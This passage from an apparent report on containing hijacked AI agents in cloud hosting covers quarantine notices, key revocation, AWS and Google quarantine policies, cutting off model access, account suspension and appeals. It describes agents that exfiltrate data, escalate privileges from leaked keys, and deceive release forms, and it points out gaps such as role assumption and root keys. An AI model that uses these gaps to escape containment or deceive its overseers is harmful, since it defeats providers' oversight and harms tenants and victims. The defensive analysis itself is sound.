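Hosting providers can start with the industry's guidance for home internet providers when writing the quarantine notice. M3AAWG's *Best Common Practices for the Use of a Walled Garden* (2007, updated 2015) says providers must explain the suspected problem, the recommended repair and how to leave quarantine. They must also include something that shows the notice is genuine, such as the customer's account number. This matters because a message about an infection looks much like a common scam. In the vulnerable-device study, two customers who doubted the provider's email replied to it to check whether it was real.

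Clear instructions may reduce the work for support staff. In the Mirai study, 42% of quarantined customers asked for extra help after the standard notice, compared with 20% after a version with numbered steps. The second group received its notices months later, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference. Livingood recommends sending warnings through several channels, because malware can delete an email before the customer reads it.

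M3AAWG also says that customers must still be able to download security updates, use emergency services online and make internet telephone calls. The cloud equivalent might be a clinic's alarm system or a company's switchboard. A provider can't reliably identify these from flow records, but it could let tenants register essential services and connections in advance so that it knows which exceptions to consider in an emergency.

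How much else should stay open depends on the attacker. Livingood distinguishes a strict walled garden, which blocks almost everything except approved sites, from a leaky one, which blocks only destinations known to be malicious. He leans towards the leaky one because it interrupts fewer calls and games. But a leaky garden would do little against agents like those of July 2026, which sent commands and data through ordinary public services. Containing a hostile agent requires a strict one, with fewer approved sites than the home provider allowed. Webmail, for example, helps a quarantined household but would give an agent an easy way to send out stolen data.

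The procedure for leaving quarantine needs the most adaptation for AI agents. M3AAWG recommends letting trusted customers leave immediately, even if they only ask to use the network as it is for a limited time. Livingood suggests checking that the request comes from the user and not the malware. A web form can't provide that check because an AI agent could fill it in and describe a convincing repair. The provider should confirm the request by telephone or through a login that the quarantined machine has never held.

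Before restoring normal access, the provider could ask the tenant to:

- explain what redirected the agent or why it exceeded its task;
- replace every key that the machine could read;
- rebuild the machine from a clean template, and check any notes or saved sessions before copying them over;
- confirm that no other copy of the agent is running.

A small tenant may never find the cause. In that case, the provider could release the rebuilt machine without the agent so the tenant's other software can run. It could also restore network access in stages, starting with the destinations the service needs.

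A provider should keep monitoring a workload after releasing it. In the study of 1,736 quarantine actions, the median gap between one quarantine and the next was four days, and about 70% of customers who reappeared did so within ten days. These figures describe household malware, but they suggest that monitoring should last more than a day or two.

The home internet provider automatically released every customer from isolation after 30 days. Automatically releasing a hostile agent could restart the attack, so a staff member should review the case on a fixed date instead. The hosting provider could also stop charging for the machine while it is isolated, since some home customers were angry about paying for a connection they couldn't use.

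Some tenants will refuse to make changes. Among the notified customers with vulnerable devices, 18% were unwilling to act, mostly because they wanted to keep their settings. One said that changing them would stop him from checking his security camera while he was away. Offering such a tenant a safer way to do the same thing is more likely to work than sending the notice again. If a tenant keeps refusing, Livingood says the provider may have to go further, up to closing the account, but he treats this as a business decision and gives no technical rule.

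## Cutting off credentials and model access

Pausing a machine doesn't cancel the keys that were on it. A key is usually a string of text, and the service that accepts it normally checks whether the key is valid, not which machine sent it. If an agent has posted its keys to a public paste site, anyone who finds them can continue the attack from another host. The July agents kept stolen credentials in a storage account outside Modal, so stopping the Modal container would have left those credentials working.

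Disabling the keys stops the agent from using them anywhere. It also affects every innocent program that uses the same keys.

### Who can revoke which credential

A long-lived key works until someone disables or deletes it, while a temporary token expires by itself. A program usually gets a temporary token by presenting a long-lived key or by querying a service on the cloud machine where it runs. Agents also carry credentials from other companies, such as a GitHub token or a model company's API key. The hosting provider can't revoke those, so it has to alert the tenant or the company that issued them.

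The table draws on AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* and Google Cloud guidance. A service account is an identity for software rather than for a person.

| Credential | Who can cut it off | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| AWS long-lived user key | The tenant; AWS can also restrict it | Changes to permissions may take a few minutes |
| AWS temporary token | The tenant, by removing its permissions | Within a few minutes; otherwise it expires after 15 minutes to 36 hours |
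| Google service-account key | The tenant, or Google if the key is exposed | It can't produce new tokens once disabled, but existing tokens continue |
| Google service-account token | The tenant, by disabling the account or denying it permissions | Immediately if the tenant disables the account; otherwise after up to 60 minutes by default, or 12 hours at most |
| Google token obtained through an outside login | The tenant, together with the company that runs the login | After up to an hour, unless the tenant blocks it sooner |
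| Another company's key | That company or the key's owner | Depends on the company |

Removing a temporary AWS token's permissions makes it useless before it expires, because AWS checks those permissions at every request. AWS's pages seem to contradict each other on whether these tokens can be revoked, but the difference is mostly one of wording. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke them once issued, while the page on disabling permissions says that tenants can.

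Google's tokens also still work after the key that produced them is deleted. A tenant that disables a service account has to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling it, or a stolen token may start working again.

The tenant should disable any long-lived key the agent holds before revoking its temporary sessions. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that cuts off everyone using a role, including anyone who took it on up to about 30 seconds after the click. Sessions that start later are unaffected, so an agent that still holds a long-lived key could take on the same role a minute later and continue. If the agent gets its tokens from the machine itself, someone has to isolate the machine or remove the role's permissions.

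That button can also make innocent users lose unsaved work. AWS lets tenants block one session by name instead, but the name can change if the agent uses one role to take on another. Blocking by source identity, a label that can't change once set, is safer, but the tenant must have set it when the session began.

When an agent logs in through another company, the tenant needs to block the agent's current tokens and also have its login at that company ended. Otherwise, the agent may be able to exchange that login for new tokens. Access that a tenant has granted to an outside vendor can be simpler to end. Under AWS's temporary delegation scheme, either an administrator or the employee who requested the access can stop it early, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*.

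### Amazon's quarantine policy

When AWS finds a customer's key in a public place, such as a code repository, it restricts the key by attaching a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to the user who owns it. The key stays active, which AWS says is to avoid disrupting production systems. AWS then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice on the customer's health dashboard.

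The policy is a list of nearly 100 forbidden actions, which AWS last edited in March 2026. A denial overrides any permission the user already has, so it applies even to an administrator. AWS doesn't explain each entry, but most fit one of these purposes:

| Harm | Examples of what the policy denies |
|---|---|
| Running up a computing bill | Starting virtual machines, buying reserved capacity, creating container clusters |
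| Using AI models at the tenant's expense | Calling models on Bedrock, accepting a new model's terms |
| Keeping access after the tenant deletes the key | Creating users, keys and roles, or changing their permissions |
| Stealing data | Listing and reading stored files, changing who may access them |
| Destroying data | Deleting stored files, scheduling the deletion of encryption keys |
| Preparing to send spam | Checking the account's email quota and text-message settings |

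The policy also stops the user from detaching policies, so a thief can't simply use the same key to remove the quarantine.

The list has grown in response to attacks. In *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, Clark (2024) counted about 29 additions made in October 2024, including five Bedrock calls that attackers had used to steal model access. Other additions covered little-known services that a group called AMBERSQUID had used to mine cryptocurrency. Clark's company, the security firm Sysdig, had discovered that operation about a year earlier, in September 2023. An agent that can read AWS's documentation could probably find another unlisted service in much less than a year.

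The quarantine policy doesn't stop a thief from shutting down and deleting virtual machines or overwriting stored files if the stolen key already had permission to do so. If the tenant's storage keeps old versions of files, the tenant should be able to restore overwritten files, because the policy does stop the thief from deleting those versions.

The quarantine policy also doesn't deny taking on a role. It applies to the user, not to the role, so a thief who can take on a powerful role may escape most of the restrictions. The newsletter *AWS Security Digest #260* reports on experiments in which AI agents did something similar, going from one leaked key to stolen data in about a minute. The agents found further credentials in a storage bucket and used them to take on a more powerful role. The quarantine's ban on reading files should have blocked the search of the bucket, but only if AWS had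 attached the policy within that minute.

Root keys are a bigger gap. A root key belongs to the account itself and can do anything in it, including closing it. Nobody can change the root user's permissions, so the quarantine presumably can't restrict a root key. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) examined 64,024 leaked keys that had worked when the company found them, and about one in six (10,625) were root keys.

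### Whether existing resources keep working

Software that depends on the exposed key can fail under the AWS quarantine policy. The policy doesn't stop any machine or delete any data, and programs that use other identities continue normally, so AWS's description of the quarantine as "not impacting the existing resources" is true only in a narrow sense.

Suppose the clinics' booking site uses the exposed key to fetch referral letters from Amazon's storage service. The site stays online because its machine is still running, but the letters no longer open. If the site also uses the key to write its logs, the logs stop too, just when the tenant needs to find out what happened. Both V3 of AWS's policy and the previous version, V2, deny reading stored files.

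Some failures would come later. The policy denies the login that programs use to download containers from Amazon's private registry. A container that is already running would continue, but a replacement might fail to start days later, when staff may have forgotten the quarantine. A company that switches off its virtual machines overnight to save money might be unable to restart them with the key in the morning.

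AWS would have trouble avoiding this with a fixed list. If it allowed the key to read files, a thief could copy them all. After attackers with valid credentials misused one of its storage encryption features, AWS said it was hard to reliably tell valid use from malicious use.

A provider could use the key's history to restrict it more precisely, still allowing reads from addresses that have used the key for months but denying reads from new ones. This would help against a thief on another network, but not against a hijacked agent on the tenant's own machine, which uses the same address as the legitimate software. AWS's notice to customers would be more accurate if it said that existing machines and data remain in place but programs using the exposed key may fail. The notice could also list the now-denied actions that the key performed in the past month.

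### Restricting a key or disabling it

Google made the opposite choice. Since June 16, 2024, it has automatically disabled service-account keys it finds in public (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*). Customers can opt out, but Google may still disable a key if someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. *Google Cloud exposed service account key*, Datadog's guide for security teams, also describes this automatic disabling.

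Disabling the key blocks unlisted actions as well as listed ones, which is safer against an inventive agent. But it can break everything that uses the key, and Liu and Martucci advise customers to consider the effect on production first. It also may not stop a thief immediately, because a token obtained just before Google disabled the key would normally work for up to an hour.

Amazon relies more on the customer to disable leaked keys. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, 929 had an AWS quarantine policy attached. Of those, 112 had the original version of the policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so those keys had been public for at least three years.

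Truffle Security, which sells software that finds leaked keys, could list the policies of only 1,157 users, so it may have missed some quarantined keys. Its figures also leave out customers who heeded AWS's warning and deleted their keys before Truffle Security could find them. The figures show that some quarantines last for years, but not how often customers ignore the warning.

Many of these keys were probably abandoned. Among accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July was three cents, although nine accounts had spent more than $10,000. Disabling an unused key harms nobody, so a provider could immediately disable exposed keys that nobody has used for 90 days and quarantine the others. If a tenant doesn't respond, the provider could set a date for disabling the quarantined key and contact the tenant again before then.

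### When several services share a key

Revoking a key causes the most disruption when several services depend on it. If the software company uses one Google service account for its agent, database and booking site, disabling that account cuts all three off from the company's cloud resources. Google Cloud recommends a separate service account for each application and warns against sharing the powerful default account.

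A tenant whose agent shares a key with other services has to decide whether to revoke that key before or after installing a new one. Google Cloud generally recommends creating the new key, installing it everywhere and then revoking the old one. This avoids an outage, but whoever stole the old key keeps access until it is revoked.

Suppose that installing the new key takes T hours, the thief does a dollars of damage per hour, and an outage would cost c dollars per hour. Then:

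- revoking first costs about cT;
- replacing first costs about aT.

T appears in both costs, so the tenant should revoke first if a is greater than c, however long the replacement takes. If five services would each lose $300 an hour, an outage costs $1,500 an hour. A thief spending $100,000 a day costs the tenant about $4,200 an hour, so the tenant should revoke the key immediately. If nobody has misused the key yet, a is harder to estimate. The comparison also works badly for data theft, because a thief can copy a customer database in the first few minutes. And c has to include harm to people such as the clinics' patients, which has no obvious dollar value.

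The provider can limit restrictions to the most damaging actions while the tenant installs new keys. It can also use its management logs to show the tenant which machines have used the old key recently. Recent logs can miss occasional uses, so the tenant should disable the old key for a while before deleting it.

Another solution is to keep real keys away from agents. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a proxy, a program between the agent and AWS, that gives each agent a fake key. The proxy checks each request, signs it with a real key and records what the agent did. If an agent turned hostile, the tenant could cancel its fake key without affecting the other agents or the booking site. The proxy would have to run on a different machine, out of the agent's reach.

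### Cutting off the agent's model

A model company can stop an agent from deciding what to do next by disabling its API key or refusing its requests, without touching the machine it runs on. If the agent has its own model key, the tenant's database and booking site are unaffected. The cutoff works no matter how many machines the agent has spread to, as long as they all use that key.

The hosting provider has to ask the model company to cut off the agent's model access, unless the provider sells that access itself. AWS sells it through Bedrock, so its quarantine can block Bedrock calls while the tenant's machines keep running. Other hosts could send the model company the machine's IP address and the exact times of its connections. If many tenants share the address, the model company may need several of these times to find the right customer. It should also check what the customer was doing,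 since its filters may flag a defender as an attacker, as happened after the Hugging Face intrusion.

As with network isolation, scripts that are already running will continue. The agent's software may also switch to a different model company, and the hosting provider may see only that the machine has started connecting to a new company. Banning the model account would remove all of its keys at once, but would also affect any innocent applications that use the account.

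### Stolen model access

Attackers can use models through other people's accounts by stealing model API keys, cloud credentials, GitHub tokens or active login sessions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) examines these thefts, based on cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

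*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 per second. The cases it describes were serious enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so they show how large the losses can be, not what a typical leaked key costs.

Some thieves resell the access through services that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which combine many stolen keys behind one gateway. One seller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a victim company was billed almost $1 million. Mixers make it difficult to cut off a particular hostile agent because the model company sees the victim's key but can't tell which of the seller's customers is using it. Revoking that key also cuts off the victim's own applications, while the gateway can move its customers to another stolen key. John Hultquist,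 Google's chief threat analyst, told Sugue that securing these resources would also protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

Revoking one key at a time may not work even within a single victim's account. One attacker repeatedly created short-lived service accounts and deleted them while watching the victim's bill. To stop this, the provider or the tenant has to block the attacker from creating accounts, as Amazon's quarantine does by denying the creation of users and keys.

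In several of the cases, the victim had never used the cloud's model services before the thief switched them on. Google's report recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. A provider could go further and keep models off until a person confirms the request through a login that the tenant's software doesn't use. That could stop a thief before the first model call, though it would delay a legitimate customer once.

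### Agents that run open-weight models

A model company can't cut off an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, because the agent doesn't need a key or a connection to the company.

If the model runs on rented graphics processors but the agent runs its commands somewhere else, the host that sees the attack can find the address of the model's machine in its flow records and ask that machine's host to pause it.

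An agent could also use a stranger's model server that doesn't require a login. Techzine reported that the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. That figure counts attacks on decoys, not how much model access criminals stole. A real server's owner is another victim, and there is no stolen key to revoke. The server's host can block connections from the agent's address or ask the owner to require a login. The owner's own software would keep working once it had the new password.

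## Suspending and terminating accounts

Revoking keys one at a time works badly if an attacker holds the tenant's root key or keeps creating new users. Suspending the account can deal with both, because the provider stops accepting any of the account's credentials. Suspension also stops the tenant's legitimate workloads and often locks tenants out of the tools they need to fix the problem.

### What suspension switches off

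The effects of suspension depend on the provider and on which part of the customer's account it suspends. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, an AWS help page, and an answer on AWS's forum to the question *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*.

| What the provider suspends | What stops | What remains | If nobody resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Google Cloud project | The project's workloads and its users' access | The tenant's other projects | Google marks it for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later |
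| A Google Cloud billing account | Every resource attached to it | Resources attached to other billing accounts | Google may permanently remove some resources |
| A person's whole Google account | That person's access to Google Cloud, Drive, Photos and other products | Cloud resources that have another active owner | A project with no other owner is suspended too |
| An AWS account | Access to machines and stored data, and all management calls | The data itself, at first | AWS closes the account after 30 days and deletes its content once the closure becomes permanent, 60 days later |

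A tenant may still be charged while its account is suspended. Under AWS's customer agreement, the tenant owes whatever AWS bills for that period, although AWS may choose to bill nothing. The tenant can't reduce the charges by deleting unused machines, because neither the tenant nor AWS's support staff can delete anything in a suspended account.

Suspension can also be narrower. The AWS agreement allows the company to suspend any part of its services, and M3AAWG suggests switching off only email for a customer who repeatedly sends spam. Google Cloud lets resellers impose a suspension that stops a customer from creating new virtual machines but leaves existing ones running. This kind of suspension would do little against an agent on an existing machine unless the provider also isolated that machine.

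If AWS suspended an account over an unpaid bill, it normally restores service within minutes of a card payment, though this can take up to 24 hours. After a suspension for abuse, the tenant usually has to fix the problem, describe the fix and wait for a review. The provider should isolate the agent's machine before lifting the suspension, or the agent may restart along with the booking site.

Termination is meant to be permanent. M3AAWG recommends it for customers who don't respond and keep generating abuse. It tells providers to consider how long the customer has been with them, the number and type of violations, and how quickly the customer dealt with them. It also lists the account's size and service level, which make commercial sense but are poor measures of the harm termination would cause, because a small account may run the booking system for dozens of clinics.

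M3AAWG says a terminated customer should get a set period to retrieve data. AWS promises 30 days after an ordinary termination if the customer has paid. Its agreement doesn't promise this period if AWS terminates for cause. AWS may do that immediately if the problem can't be fixed, or if the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of suspension. A provider could close a customer's account immediately and delete the data later. Keeping the data takes some storage, but it lets the provider reverse a mistaken termination.

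### Whether to suspend first

M3AAWG usually recommends giving the customer notice and time for a repair before suspending an account. But when a report describes active harm, Ahosting's *How to Handle an Abuse Report or Compromised Client Site* recommends suspending the site or account before investigating. Its main argument is that other tenants are already suffering. If one website sends spam, mail systems may start rejecting messages from everyone on the server. Ahosting says a suspension takes one click to reverse, while getting a server's address off a blocklist takes days.

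Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, advises hosts in *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) to act on any credible report of spam, malware or botnet activity by discarding all traffic to the customer's address until they can reach the customer. The large cloud companies give customers more time by default. AWS sends the customer a notice and may block resources or suspend the account if there is no reply within 24 hours. According to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, Google also warns customers first, except when a violation creates a security emergency.

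Ahosting's argument is strongest for shared hosting, where tenants send mail from one address, and weaker if each tenant has a separate address. Even a spamming website doesn't always justify suspending the whole account, because the provider could block the site's outgoing mail and leave its pages online. Suspension may not even stop the spam, since, according to Ahosting, messages already in the mail queue keep going out after the site is offline.

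Ahosting also says abuse reports are usually accurate, because most come from automated systems that detected the traffic. That may be true of the reports a small host receives, but a host that suspends an account after every report is easy to exploit, as Canali and colleagues showed by sending false complaints.

Fraudulent accounts are the exception to M3AAWG's order, since they should get neither a warning nor their data. In 2012, some hosts told Spamhaus that half of their new subscriptions were fraudulent. Spamhaus observed that the people behind such accounts rarely answer emails or return calls, so a failed attempt to reach the customer is some evidence of fraud. That evidence is weaker if the customer was probably asleep, or if the notice went to a mailbox that the hijacked agent manages.

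Suppose the software company with the clinics' booking site is honest, and someone hijacks its agent on a Friday evening. At 21:00 the provider receives reliable evidence that the agent is breaking into other companies' systems.

If the provider gives the customer 24 hours' notice before acting, the agent may keep going until 21:00 on Saturday. The July agents took over several Hugging Face clusters in about half that time.

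If the provider suspends the account first, the attack from it stops within minutes, but the booking site also goes offline. If nobody reviews the case until 09:00 on Monday, clinics can't take online bookings for 60 hours. The company's engineers may be available to help all weekend, but they can't read the logs or replace the keys while the account is suspended.

Customers describe this problem in Google Cloud's forums. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, one says it is ready to replace every key and delete unauthorised resources, among other repairs, but the suspension prevents it from finishing them. Tanveer116004 (2026) reports the same problem with a production system that was completely down. Outsiders can't check either story, but both fit Google's statement that users lose access to a suspended project. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, an AWS customer in this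 situation can reply that it is unable to make the repair and promise to do so immediately if AWS restores its access.

Neither order works well when the tenant is honest and the agent moves fast. The provider would do better to isolate the agent's machine, block the account from creating machines and keys, and call the tenant at the same time. This keeps the booking site running. Suspending the whole account makes sense if the attacker controls the account, or if new hostile workloads appear faster than the provider can isolate them.

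### Innocent customers cut off

On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications and databases. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), written by two Railway employees, says that Google did this incorrectly, as part of an automated action against many accounts. It puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC, but its timeline has Railway's alarms going off at 22:10 and staff identifying the cause at 22:19, so the suspension probably began by 22:10.

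Google restored access to the account at 22:29. The outage lasted until about 06:14 the next morning because Google's systems didn't bring the machines, disks and network back at the same time. The last disk was ready at 23:54, and Railway's network could carry users' traffic again at 01:38. Railway then had to release a backlog of jobs slowly. The burst of repeated requests also led GitHub to limit Railway's connections, which blocked some logins. Ahosting's one click may be enough to restore a single website, but a complicated platform can take hours to recover from a suspension of less than half an hour.

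The outage also cut off machines that Google didn't own. The workloads that Railway kept on AWS and on its own hardware continued to run, but the system that told Railway's network where to find them was on Google Cloud. When the network's saved copy of those routes expired, visitors could no longer reach any workload on the platform. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this design.

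According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), Railway has 3 million users. They couldn't retrieve their backups during the outage because Railway's dashboard and API were also down. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

InfoQ reports that Google gave no public explanation. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* reports that Google had found a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had already warned the affected users. Railway says Google did not contact individual customers before the suspension. Google may have sent a general warning that nobody at Railway saw or recognised, but neither company has published one. Nor have they said whether any of Railway's users were mining. If some were, Google could have named them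 and asked Railway to remove them, which would have spared Railway's other users.

Smaller companies have had more trouble getting their accounts back. Andrew Ayer runs SSLMate, which helps customers manage the certificates that secure their websites. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes one suspension in 2024 and two more on consecutive Fridays in autumn 2025. Each time, SSLMate lost access to nearly all of the customer Google Cloud accounts it worked with. The third suspension lasted about three days. Ayer appealed on the Friday, and the first reply, on Sunday, was an automated message that the suspension now covered everything.

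Google never told Ayer the reason. During the first suspension, it asked him to write from the address linked to the account, then rejected his message because that address was disabled. It also asked for project identifiers that he could only look up by logging in. Ayer now has to choose between a login method that is harder for customers to set up and one that relies on long-lived keys, which can leak. So the suspensions may make his customers less secure.

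DigitalOcean's *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident* gives the clearest account of the provider's side. In May 2019, a startup called Raisup created ten virtual machines that immediately ran at full load. DigitalOcean's automatic defence against cryptocurrency mining checked the account's payment history before acting, but Raisup had none because it was using free credit. DigitalOcean locked the account and powered off its machines.

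Raisup replied within 13 minutes, but DigitalOcean took 12 hours to unlock the account. The employee who unlocked it forgot to mark the heavy processor use as approved, and the same system locked Raisup out again three hours later. After another 29 hours, a second employee refused to restore the account, partly because it shared a login key with an older account. Raisup's founder complained on Twitter, and DigitalOcean reversed the decision the same day. Raisup had been locked out for about 46 of the previous 49 hours. The Register's *'We lost everything, our servers, and one year of database backups'* (2019) describes Raisup as a two-person company whose entire infrastructure was in that account.

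Raisup looked a lot like a fraudulent customer, with no payment history, a sudden burst of computing and a link to another account. If a provider wrongly applies M3AAWG's exception for fraud, the customer loses the warning and the data as well as the service. The provider can reduce this risk by withholding a suspected fraudster's data but keeping it until any appeal is over.

Raisup and SSLMate both had their accounts restored for the last time after their cases drew publicity. SSLMate's story had just reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. The same thing happened in November 2026 to a developer whose general Google account was disabled by mistake. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google blamed its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and restored this one within a day. Millions of people had seen the developer's post, and a Google DeepMind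 employee had publicly promised a fix, but most people have only the appeal form. These cases are a biased sample because wrongful suspensions that nobody notices don't make the news, so we can't tell from them how often providers make mistakes. DigitalOcean says most appeals come from real abusers, but it gives no figures.

Providers also cut customers off by accident. Google accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, a pension fund with 615,000 members, and had not accused the fund of anything. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes the resulting outage, but its introduction treats Railway's suspension as a repeat of the same failure. MongoDB's *Accounts Locked Out* (2025) describes another accident, in which an outdated billing process locked customers out for more than three hours but left their databases in place. Better evidence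 or a fairer appeal wouldn't have prevented either accident. A backup with a different company helps after both accidents and wrongful suspensions.

### Contracts and the law

A tenant's rights depend first on the contract. AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the account poses a security risk to anyone. The tenant is responsible for everything that happens under the account, even if a stranger did it, except to the extent that AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. A company whose agent was hijacked therefore can't object that it never authorised the attack.

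If the provider suspends an account by mistake, the agreement excludes compensation for lost profits and downtime, and caps other liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. For a tenant that pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400, no matter how many clinics lost bookings. A wrongful suspension therefore costs the provider little, although some countries' laws may override these terms.

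US courts have enforced this kind of contract. In January 2021, a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the social network Parler, which AWS had suspended over violent posts. Parler argued that it was entitled to 30 days to fix any breach, but the judge found that the contract allowed immediate suspension.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act further protects US providers from civil liability for restricting, in good faith, material that they consider obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It covers plain hosting as well as social networks. It is less clear whether a port scan or a mining program counts as "material". In 2008, a federal court in Illinois applied the protection to Comcast's blocking of bulk email, but a connection attempt lacks the kind of content an email has. In a dispute over scanning, a host would probably be safer relying on its contract.

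The EU's Digital Services Act gives suspended customers more rights, but some of them apply only to online platforms, which store information and also spread it to the public at a user's request. Ordinary cloud and web hosting usually falls outside that category.

| Duty under the Digital Services Act | Plain hosting | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in the terms how and why the provider restricts users | Yes | Yes |
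| Offer a way to report illegal content | Yes | Yes |
| Give affected customers a statement of reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Run a free internal complaint system | No | Yes, except small companies |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No | Yes, except small companies |

The statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether the provider used automated tools, and how the customer can challenge it. The provider must send it no later than when the restriction takes effect, so it can still suspend an account without warning the customer beforehand. The Act also encourages providers to act quickly, because a host that knows about illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't remove the content promptly.

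The duty to give reasons applies when a provider restricts a customer because information the customer supplied is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, which clearly covers a phishing page. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* classes phishing pages and malware as content-based abuse, separate from other kinds. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether the duty also covers a suspension for scanning or flooding a victim with traffic. The customer could argue that the attacking program is information stored on the server, while the provider could answer that it acted on the traffic and never looked at the program. The Act does exempt deceptive bulk advertising, so a host may not have to give a spammer reasons.

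A platform's own customers are in an even weaker position. Railway's users had no contract with Google, which presumably didn't have their contact details. The Act requires a statement of reasons only if the provider has those details.

### What a usable appeal needs

To appeal effectively, a customer needs a specific reason to respond to. DigitalOcean told one customer, quoted in *Are you training your customer support to be like this*, that it couldn't disclose which factors had led to the lock because this would weaken its security systems. Revealing exact thresholds would help attackers, but a provider can describe the suspicious activity without revealing them. For example, the provider could write, "Your machine at this address tried to log in to 4,000 servers between 20:10 and 20:40." This would help an honest tenant find the problem without telling a guilty one anything new.

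The tenant must also be able to gather evidence. ErikaB (2026) says in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, a guide for Google Cloud customers, that customers who appeal must explain what caused the problem, what they did to fix it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. A tenant without access to its logs can only guess at the cause and at whether there was a compromise. The form for locked-out customers also includes a question about why Google suspended the project, which SSLMate could not have answered. The provider could help by giving the tenant read-only access to its logs through a new login and by including the relevant flow records in its notice.

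A person with the authority to restore the account should handle the appeal. ErikaB, a community manager at Google, says ordinary support staff can't see the status of an appeal, and that submitting a second appeal can move the customer back in the queue. The provider should give the tenant a named contact or a monitored telephone line, and verify the caller with details the agent could not have read. The tenant should be able to reach the provider this way even if their usual email address is part of the suspended account.

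DigitalOcean considered requiring two employees to agree before they finally reject an appeal, and replacing its standard rejection with a reply that explains the decision. It also considered exempting an account from automatic action for a time after an employee unlocks it. That would have prevented Raisup's second lockout, but exempting all activity would be risky after a hijacking. The provider could exempt only the activity it has reviewed, such as Raisup's processor use, and keep monitoring everything else.

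Providers should have deadlines too. Google's FAQ says a team member will answer an appeal within two business days, but ErikaB acknowledges that some customers wait up to three weeks. In *Project suspended for 14+ days due to “abusive activity consistent with hijacking”*, a customer who said they had replaced every key was still waiting after more than a week. Over a weekend, even a two-business-day wait can keep a business offline for four calendar days. A provider could promise a first human review within a few hours when production systems are down. If it missed that deadline, it could restore the workloads that show no sign of compromise and keep the agent's machine isolated.

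The tenant needs its data before the appeal is over. According to one version of Google's FAQ, suspended customers have to appeal to regain access to their data. DigitalOcean told the customer above that it would permanently delete the data in ten days, which would be too soon if an appeal took three weeks. While an appeal is pending, the provider should pause the countdown to deletion. It could also give a verified tenant a copy of the customer database and the booking records, so that the company can reopen the site elsewhere. It should hold back the agent's own disk, which may contain stolen data, until someone has checked it.

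## Seizing domains, servers and upstream links

Suspending an account works only if the host is willing to act, and some hosts ignore complaints. An agent can also spread across so many hosts that no single suspension stops it. In either case, other parties can take over a domain name, remove a server from its data centre, or cut a host's connection to the rest of the internet. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from operations against botnets.

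A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Each computer regularly contacts a control server for instructions, such as which spam to send. Cleaning hundreds of thousands of computers is slow, so most takedowns target the control servers. The computers stay infected but stop receiving instructions.

An infected computer usually finds its control server by looking up a domain name. The registry for the domain's ending, such as .org, records which name servers hold the domain's details, and those name servers return the control server's address. Anyone who takes control of the registry's record or the name servers can send the infected computers to a sinkhole, a harmless server that logs their addresses. Internet providers can then warn the owners.

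| Level | Who usually acts | Authority | Who else can lose service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Police or a company such as Microsoft, through the registry | A court order | Everyone with a name under that domain |
| Physical server | Police, at the data centre | A search warrant | Every tenant on the machine or in the same enclosure |
| Upstream link | The networks that connect the host to the internet | Their contract with the host | Every customer of the host |

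### Microsoft's takeover of 3322.org

3322.org was a Chinese dynamic DNS service. Such a service gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing, such as a webcam on a home connection. Each name is a subdomain of a domain the service owns. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Disrupts Nitol Botnet in Piracy Sweep* (2012) explains that attackers like these services because, if a host disconnects one of their servers, they can point the same name at another.

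The case began with Nitol, malware that Microsoft's researchers found on about 20% of the computers they bought in several Chinese cities. Microsoft traced it to 3322.org and told a federal court in Virginia that more than 70,000 of the domain's subdomains hosted some 500 strains of malware. The domain's owner was in China, but the .org registry is in Virginia, so the court could give Microsoft temporary control of 3322.org.

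The 70,000 names were less than 3% of the 2.75 million under 3322.org. To spare the others, Microsoft worked with the DNS company Nominum on a filter:

1. The registry sent all lookups for 3322.org to name servers that Nominum ran for Microsoft.
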